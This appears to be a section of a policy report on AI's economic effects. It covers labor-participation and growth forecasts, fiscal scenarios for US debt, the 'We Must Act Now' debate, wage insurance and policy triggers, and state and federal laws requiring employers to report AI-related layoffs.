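Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025 and was last below 60% for a full year in the 1960s, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Part of the forecast fall comes from an aging population. Economists expected participation to be 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points to AI. That is roughly 11 million of about 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

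Yet the same economists expected unemployment of only 6% in that scenario. Most people who lost work would stop looking for it, and the unemployment rate does not count them.

Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expected growth of only 3.3% a year in the five years to 2030, whereas the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15.4% in 2030. Much of the difference comes from how fast AI spreads. In the economists' rapid scenario, people use generative AI for only 24% of working hours in 2030. In their written explanations, the economists often cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and many also mentioned shortages of energy and chips.

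#### What the forecasters disagree about

In economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, about 16% from disagreement over what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement over how fast AI would advance. Better tests of AI models would therefore not settle most of the dispute. These shares are approximate, because each scenario combined office work with robotics and two people may have pictured different machines.

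The ranges matter more for policy than the medians. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. A government that prepared only for the median of 55% would be unprepared for much of that range.

The sample is also small and self-selected. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121, only two of whom came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Participants saw charts of past data as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts toward historical trends. The survey closed before much of the progress in AI agents in 2026. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were similar.

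#### Which policies they support

| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 72% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37% | 35% | 39% | 48% |
| Job guarantee: a federal job at $15 an hour or more | 14% | 35% | 29% | 57% |

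The forecasts do not explain these preferences. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, yet they supported it least. Each proposal also included a funding source. The basic income required a 15% tax on all goods and services, so some opponents may have disliked the tax more than the payments.

The survey asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the 37% reflects economists' views in a world where they think AI is unlikely to take most jobs. It doesn't measure how many would want a basic income if AI did take most jobs.

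### Four fiscal scenarios

Reasoning in a linear chain from lost jobs to lost taxes to rising debt can be very misleading about government budgets, even when the job losses are real. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the US federal budget over 30 years, starting from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%.

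| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years, compared with projection | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% of GDP |
| Jobs lost and new jobs created | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% of GDP |
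| Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% of GDP |

Debt ends up lower than projected in all four scenarios, including the two with large job losses, but the improvement may not last. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not with national income. Congress has usually kept taxes and many kinds of spending fairly stable as a share of GDP, and if it did so again, much of the gain would disappear.

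Growth is much faster in the fourth scenario than in the second, yet debt is the same, because the federal government taxes capital so lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would collect about 15% of the extra capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% of the richest fifth's income. At the higher rate, debt would be about 81% of GDP instead of 126%.

These scenarios cannot show how likely job losses are, because the 2% and 6% are assumptions. Dynan and colleagues also assume that longer hours, better skills or more capital make up for the missing workers, so output does not fall. They mention that saving by richer households could leave the economy short of demand, but they do not pursue this possibility. Their work is useful for tax and spending decisions but much less useful for setting interest rates.

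### Matching the method to the decision

#### Retraining particular workers

An agency can choose whom to retrain without forecasting national unemployment. It can use exposure scores to rank occupations, then check which workers would struggle to change jobs. Manning and Aguirre, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found that workers more exposed to AI tend to be better able to change jobs. Millions of exposed workers would still not find it easy to move, and many of them have clerical or administrative jobs. Payroll data can then show where employers have begun to hire less.

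Evidence from earlier programs matters more for designing the training. American government programs have had mixed results. The more successful ones screen applicants, train them for local industries that are hiring and support them along the way. Workers who received training and other help under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost jobs to imports, earned more for years, but the gain faded within a decade. One possible reason is that technology kept changing what employers wanted. Several short courses may therefore suit displaced workers better than one long one.

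History also suggests that programs for displaced workers should track what happens to those workers. Later research on Chinese imports found that employment in the hardest-hit places generally recovered, almost entirely because new people entered those labor markets. An agency that judged its program by local employment could declare success while the people it was meant to help remained out of work.

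#### Interest rates and government spending

Central banks need models that include demand, such as Fornaro and Wolf's. Exposure scores don't indicate how owners will spend their profits, and Korinek and colleagues' model cannot produce a slump.

A central bank can change interest rates within weeks, so it does not need to know in 2026 what AI will do by 2030. It can watch inflation and employment and use a model to interpret them. Governments move more slowly, so planning ahead is more valuable for them. Unemployment insurance is an exception, because spending on it rises automatically when people lose jobs.

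#### Taxing capital or automation

The case for higher taxes on capital depends on who receives the gains from AI. If most income went to owners of capital, the fiscal scenarios suggest that the tax rate would greatly affect how much governments could spend. But Dynan and colleagues warn that higher rates discourage investment and that capital can move abroad. Since wages depend on the supply of capital, a poorly designed tax could also hurt workers. Policymakers can weigh these effects with a general-equilibrium model, but not with a count of lost jobs.

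The right rate for an automation tax depends on how displaced workers fare. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the argument for such a tax currently rests on theory.

#### Income support if labor's share falls sharply

Long-run models are the best guide here, because no large economy has experienced a collapse in labor's share of income. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the labor share to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 45% by 2050, and AI specialists expected 40%. These figures use a different measure from the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model, so only the size of the fall is comparable.

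A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defense and interest. Introducing it because of a scenario with a 14% probability would be very expensive if the scenario never happened. The government could instead design the program in advance and decide what evidence would justify introducing it, which would cost little.

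### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement organized by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement. Nearly 2,000 people had signed it within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

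The statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. It mentions both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans".

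It recommends no particular law, tax or program. It also does not give a probability for any outcome, explain who would do the steering, or name evidence that would show whether it had worked. Axios attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. People who want higher taxes on capital and people who want only better data could both sign.

#### The case against waiting for evidence

When the statement came out, Korinek said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Economists need time to collect and analyze data, and legislators need time to agree. Much of the debate about Chinese imports took place only after the damage to workers and towns was entrenched. Waiting may also be risky because, in Korinek and Suh's model, employment can look healthy until machines can do nearly everything.

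Waiting may also close off some choices. Dynan and colleagues argue that if the gains go mainly to a small group of owners, those owners will have more power to block changes by the time the evidence is clear.

#### The case against acting on a story

The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine's development. The economist Noah Smith explains why he did not sign in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He argues that inventors rarely know whether their inventions will replace workers or help them, and that a panel of experts would be no better at predicting this. His example is Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

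Smith also points out that employment rates among Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that there is no emergency now, but weak evidence about the future. His argument about steering is stronger. Early policies can also help the wrong people, as retraining based on Frey and Osborne's scores might have done.

The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. Cochrane and Smith object most to officials choosing which kinds of AI companies should build, a choice that requires a forecast for each technology. Korinek's argument about delay applies best to slow-moving institutions, such as unemployment offices, that would be useful whatever effects AI has. A government could accept both arguments by preparing those institutions and leaving the choice of technology to companies.

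### Policies that pay off in several scenarios

Dynan and colleagues suggest treating some policies as insurance. A government could start a small, modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance now and expand it if job losses grew. The program would help people displaced by trade or older technology even if AI fell short of expectations. The government could also buy modest amounts of company shares through a public fund, so that citizens would receive part of the profits if income shifted toward capital, though the shares could lose value. In an interview for Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, Dynan said that people can agree on such preparation without agreeing about what AI will do.

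Wage insurance is a good example because its cost rises and falls with the harm. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, it paid eligible workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. In the running example, if the loss of 106,000 jobs takes two years, about 56,000 people have to find other work. Suppose each moves from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $40,000, and the insurance covers workers of all ages. It would pay each person $20,000 over two years, or about $1.1 billion in total. If the loss took ten years, retirements could account for all the lost jobs and the program would pay almost nothing.

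The American insurance program shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000, according to research that Karger and colleagues cite, even though such insurance could make people less eager to look for better-paying jobs. The program also paid for itself through its effects on government budgets. Congress let the authorization for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 are not eligible.

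#### Automatic triggers

A trigger is a rule that starts a policy when a statistic crosses a set level. Dynan and colleagues give the examples of starting adjustment assistance if unemployment stays above a threshold, and buying shares if capital's share of income rises above a set level. Legislators can agree on a trigger before they agree on a forecast, and the policy starts without another vote if the level is crossed.

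A program triggered by an economic statistic may fail to start when it is needed if the statistic is badly chosen. If the economists' median forecasts for rapid progress came true, a program set to start at 7% unemployment would still be inactive in 2050, when AI would have pushed about 11 million people out of the labor force. The labor force participation rate would reflect those losses, but it also falls as the population ages. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 avoids much of that problem, but it would miss the younger workers who were hurt first in the payroll study. A sensible trigger would combine several measures.

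### Laws that collect the data

American legislators have begun collecting data on AI's effect on jobs, mostly by asking employers. New York added a question about AI to its mass-layoff notices in 2025. No business gave AI as a reason in the first year, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), which concludes that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs or employers were not admitting it.

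Employers have been more willing to blame AI in public than in the New York notices. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 a year earlier. The two sources cover different employers, but the contrast suggests that whether employers blame AI depends partly on who is asking.

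In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of AI's effect on the state's workforce, a dashboard to track it by sector and a 180-day review of the law on layoff notices (HRD, *Gov. Newsom launches California AI jobs study, signals WARN Act changes*). On 30 September he signed Senate Bill 951, which requires employers to include information about AI in those notices if AI "wholly or substantially" caused the job losses. Unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law doesn't change how large a layoff must be to require a notice, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains, so employers still won't have to report smaller cuts.

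Layoff notices also miss jobs that employers never fill, which is where the payroll study found most of the change. The proposed federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would address this. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced it in November 2025 (Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025)), and a House version followed in June 2026 (Rep. Steven Horsford's office's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026)). The Senate bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they left open because of it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). Counting hires as well as losses would correct one of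 the linear chain's main omissions.

All of these measures rely on employers to identify the cause of a layoff, which is a serious weakness if benefits depend on the answer. A New Jersey bill would give people displaced by AI an extra 26 weeks of unemployment insurance, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Two bookkeepers with the same needs could then receive different support because their former employers described the layoffs differently. Benefits for anyone whose occupation is shrinking would avoid this problem, as would a trigger based on payroll records and surveys of AI use, because neither requires an employer to explain why a job disappeared.
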